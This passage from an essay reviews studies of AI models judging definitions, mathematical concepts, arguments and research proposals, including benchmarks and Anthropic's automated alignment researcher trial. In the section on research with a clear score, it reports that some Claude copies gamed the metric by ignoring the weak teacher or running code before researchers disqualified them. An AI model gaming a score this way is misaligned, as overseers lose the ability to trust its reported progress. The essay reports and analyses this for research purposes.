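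The people didn't agree closely with each other either. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 57% to 78% of the items, but people who reject most items will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of people, and was 0.42 between Opus and the majority verdict. Opus was too lenient, but it tended to favour the same counterexamples as the people did, so a stricter threshold might correct part of the problem.

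One definition called a game an activity done for fun, and everyone accepted the counterexample of a professional poker player who doesn't enjoy the work. A later counterexample in the same chain described children playing make-believe without fixed rules. Opus counted this as a game, citing developmental psychologists and ordinary usage, but four of the five people said it wasn't one. Like the thermostat in the dispute about goals, make-believe can't settle whether a definition fits, because people disagree about how to classify it.

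Formal definitions would prevent some of the mistakes. One definition required neighbours to live in close proximity, and a model's counterexample was a farming family whose nearest neighbours live two miles away. The people and Opus all rejected the counterexample, since two miles can count as close in the countryside. If the definition had given a distance, a program could have checked whether it excluded the farm, but not whether the families are neighbours.

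All the models in the experiment date from 2025 or earlier. Drucker and Mahowald did not ask people to play the same game for 50 rounds, and people might also produce a 95-word definition of a sandwich. Philosophers have improved their analyses of concepts such as causation, but this took decades.

### Inventing mathematical concepts

The models in the counterexample game were given the concept to define. Mathematicians also have to decide which concepts are worth defining. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FERMAT, an environment in which a program can practise this.

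FERMAT treats the growth of a mathematical theory as a Markov decision process. The state is everything found so far, stored as a network of definitions, conjectures and theorems. An action adds a definition or a conjecture, or sends a conjecture to the automatic prover Z3. The program has nine rules for making new definitions from old ones. One rule adds "there exists", and can turn the relation x × z = y into "there exists a z such that x × z = y", which means that x divides y. Another rule counts the things that satisfy a condition, so it can produce the number of divisors of y, and the prime numbers are those with exactly two divisors.

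Most combinations of these rules yield nothing of interest, and the number of combinations grows very quickly, so the program needs a score to choose which concepts to develop further. Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, write short Python programs to compute this score. They ran each one in FERMAT, counted how many items from a textbook list it found, and gave the best ones back to the model to improve. The list for number theory had 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems. A second list had 67 items about a finite field, in this case a number system with 27 elements.

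This method of evolving programs is called FunSearch. Tsoukalas and colleagues also tested their own version, EvoAbstract, in which a language model regularly picks out useful pieces of successful programs and stores them for reuse. The table shows the average number of items on the list that each method found in a one-minute run.

| How the program chose concepts | Starting from zero, "next number" and equality | Starting from basic arithmetic | Finite field |
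|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Preferring concepts built in few steps | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Scores that GPT-4o wrote in one attempt | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

GPT-4o's own measure of which concepts are interesting did barely better than chance, and worse than a preference for short constructions. Repeated testing improved the scoring rules a great deal, even though a smaller model wrote them. EvoAbstract beat FunSearch from only one of the three starting points, and its results there varied widely between runs, so the experiment doesn't show that storing reusable pieces helps.

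Starting from zero, the next-number function and equality, the program rediscovered addition, multiplication, divisibility and the function that counts divisors. Starting from arithmetic, it also found powers and prime numbers. It was worse at making conjectures. In the finite field, it defined the operation of adding an element to itself three times but never conjectured that the result is always zero. Its best scores also gave too much weight to equality, which filled the theory with redundant statements. By the time it found the primes, the theory had grown so large that the program could do little with them.

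The experiment shows that a machine can learn which concepts deserve attention if someone can say which past choices were good. Tsoukalas and colleagues could take that information from a textbook, but alignment researchers have no list of 180 correct definitions to reward a program for finding. They could train a score on mathematics and apply it to alignment, but a score trained to rate concepts like primes highly may not help them judge definitions of deception.

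### Predicting which concepts people will value

Mathematicians show which results they value by naming them, putting them on lists or describing them as the main results of a file. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) used these signs to test whether a program can recognise an important theorem before anyone has used it. Most of the data came from Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean.

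Gangloff took simple measurements of each theorem, such as the lengths of its statement, its proof and the chain of earlier results it rests on. A statistical model then learned how much weight to give each measurement. When it compared a theorem that contributors had marked as a main result with an unmarked one from the same field, it ranked the marked theorem higher 78% of the time. The figure was 83% for theorems on curated lists and for theorems with names. Including how often later proofs used a theorem did not improve the rankings. People tended to single out theorems whose statements were short relative to their proofs and whose proofs drew on several fields.

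Definitions were much harder to predict. Mathlib's contributors had marked 2,735 of its 43,306 handwritten definitions as the main ones. The figures below are again the chance of ranking a marked item above an unmarked one, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Basis for the prediction | Main definitions |
|---|---|
| Weights learned from theorems | 52% |
| A language model's rating | 55% |
| The definition's own form | 61% |
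| How much later work used it | 68% |

Gangloff concludes that judging a definition requires hindsight, because mathematicians value definitions for what they make possible, whereas they value theorems for their content. Condensed sets fit this pattern, since they attracted little attention until Scholze used them in a proof. Gangloff suggests that an automated explorer keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use. Use would be a weaker test in alignment, where theorists relied for years on a trivial definition of having a goal.

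The need for hindsight may be smaller than these figures suggest. Contributors know what a definition is for, so they can mark it as important when they write the file, before anyone else has used it. Gangloff's measurements don't include that knowledge. The language models used as judges, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, were also far from the best available in November 2026.

Gangloff also tested whether the profile could pick out a real theorem from close variants written by a language model, such as special cases and weaker versions. Without clues from the surrounding text, it ranked the real theorem first in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for guessing, and the advantage disappeared on kinds of variant absent from the training data. The test used theorems, but definitions also require choosing among close variants. Scholze took years to make that choice for diamonds, and the same kind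 of choice separates Harms's formula for power from its attempted repairs.

Another study suggests that models may confuse what is interesting with what is difficult. Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, asked 12 language models and 63 people with some college mathematics to rate the same competition problems. The models' average interest ratings matched people's fairly well, but difficulty explained at least 90% of the variation in the reasoning models' interest ratings, compared with an average of 47% for individual people.

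People's answers also varied more than most models' answers did. Mishra and colleagues compared groups by how far, on average, one group's ratings on a 100-point scale would have to move to match the distribution of another's. The distance was 9.5 points between two random halves of the human group. Between people and a single model, it ranged from 12.4 points for Mistral 7B, a small and weak model, to 21.9 for OpenAI's o3. Pooling several models' answers reduced the distance from people to about 9. This supports using reviewers with different training when searching for definitions, although the study included only 18 school-level problems.

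### Judging arguments

People reviewing thousands of candidate definitions would want models to identify the serious objections. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) tested a closely related ability. The index, from Redwood Research and Anthropic, combines three benchmarks on questions that nobody can settle by experiment or proof.

The largest part, LMCA, counts for 60% of the score. It contains 560 short texts that defend a position, for example in decision theory or on the risks of AI, and 1,461 arguments against them. Experts rated each argument, and the models rate it too. According to the research group Epoch AI, a model's score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts don't agree perfectly, Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score about 85.

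The other two parts count for 20% each. ACCoRD checks whether a model's opinions are consistent, for example whether it avoids giving "A and B" a higher probability than A. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which others can predict the agent's behaviour or the agent interacts with copies of itself. Epoch AI notes that guessing would get 40% right, but the index rescales scores so that guessing earns 0. Perfect scores on both parts and 85 on LMCA would give 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91, the index's estimated ceiling.

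In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. The best scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of slowing. Fable 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, so most of the room for improvement is in the other two parts. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would approach the ceiling on LMCA about a year later.

If that forecast is right, models will soon judge written arguments about as well as the experts who rated them. This is the best evidence against the strong version of the bottleneck claim, because weighing an objection to a position is much like deciding whether a counterexample refutes a definition. A model can also rate a new argument against a position fairly accurately, even if another model wrote it, when given the rating guide and three graded arguments against the same position.

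The human ratings come from a small group, though. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the arguments, and other people rated only some. On a sample of about 50, four to six people gave independent ratings and then spent seven to eight hours discussing them. Agreement was high, but a model that matches these ratings has learned that group's standards. Consistency doesn't show that a model's judgments are correct either, since a model that always called a ruinous AI corrigible would be perfectly consistent.

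### Judging research proposals

Models do much worse at choosing between research proposals. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests whether a model can tell which of two proposals for AI safety experiments researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, which form 92 pairs, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them.

Fable 5 chose correctly 60% of the time. None of the other 18 models, including Opus 5, the best model on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, did significantly better than guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would get 77% right.

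Even Fable 5's result is uncertain. Random guessers' scores on 92 pairs typically vary by about 5 points around 50%, so the luckiest of 19 guessers would also score around 60%. Fable 5 improved when it reasoned for longer, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest, which is better evidence of real ability. It improved by the same amount when it had to score one proposal at a time.

Some of the models' mistakes were unrelated to research. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy on pairs written for the same prompt rose by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

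The task was difficult for the researchers, whose first judgements agreed with their colleagues' only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the strongly confident judgements. Restricting the test to proposals with clearly different scores raised agreement further. The 77% figure therefore applies to the cases on which experts are most likely to agree.

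Discussion might also help people judge definitions, since they often start by disagreeing, but reaching agreement doesn't show that their answer is right. TASTE measures whether a model shares researchers' preferences among proposals, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which succeeded.

The gap between the two benchmarks may arise because a judge can find most of an argument's strengths and weaknesses in its text, while the value of a proposal depends on how the experiment would turn out and what other researchers need. If so, models may be better at judging whether a counterexample refutes a definition than at predicting whether the definition will be useful. Gangloff's results for definitions also suggest this.

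### Research with a clear score

Models do far better when a number tells them whether they are making progress. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. It is a stand-in for the problem people would face in supervising machines more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap that a training method recovers:

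(strong model after training − weak teacher) / (best possible strong model − weak teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of the answers right and the strong model could get 80% at best, a score of 0.23 means the trained model gets 64.6% right, and 0.97 means 79.4%. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. The nine copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared results with each other.

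The improvement only partly carried over. On new tasks, the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, while the second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics and made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic notes that it tested only one idea in this trial, with a simple scoring method.

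Some of the copies also gamed the score. In the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak model and told the strong model to pick that answer. In a coding task, one ran the code to find out whether it worked, instead of predicting whether it would. These methods are counterexamples to the score as a definition of good supervision, because they score well without the strong model learning anything from the weak one. Anthropic's researchers spotted them and disqualified the results.

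The episode resembles a small-scale search for definitions, except that people had supplied the formula. Anthropic chose the problem because it had a single objective measure of success, and says most alignment problems aren't as neat.

The experiment also bears on whether machines need good judgement to find good ideas. Anthropic suggests that many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of taste, and that evaluation could then become the main bottleneck. But quantity wasn't enough. When all nine copies started from the same instructions, they quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Giving each copy a different starting point, even a vague one, helped a lot, while prescribing every step hurt progress. A search for definitions would probably need the same variety, or it might keep producing versions of the same idea.

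### Reports from researchers

In *ai for agent foundations etc*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, someone asked how much AI was helping with agent foundations and similar theoretical work. One researcher replied that a colleague tried to give language models tasks at least once a day. The models were most useful for finding known facts, like an improved search engine. They could sometimes combine these facts into a technically dense but conceptually simple proof, and they often wrote useful code. For anything new, they were "almost always useless", producing relevant-sounding words that made no sense together.

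The comment describes one small team's experience and predates Claude Fable and OpenAI's Sol models. When another reader asked whether those models were any better, the team was still testing them. Models have since become much stronger at proofs, so the comment's claims about proofs are out of date. It is harder to tell whether its claims about new theory still hold, because no prover or score can be used to check whether a new concept makes sense.

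Other researchers already use models to work on definitions. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames* (2026), a paper on the logic of what agents can bring about, reports the use of AI tools to discuss definitions, examples and proof strategies. The researchers reviewed and verified everything themselves. "Discuss" could mean anything from proposing a definition to improving its wording, so it is unclear how much of the conceptual work the tools did.

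Gangloff is more specific about how the work was divided. The main ideas were his own, and AI helped to "operationalize" them, which means turning a vague notion such as interestingness into something a program can measure. AI also wrote code, ran parts of the experiments and drafted sections of the paper, while Gangloff corrected mistakes and decided what to keep. Operationalizing a concept is close to what Africa called formalization, but Gangloff doesn't say how much time the help saved him, so his account can't be used to test Africa's forecast.
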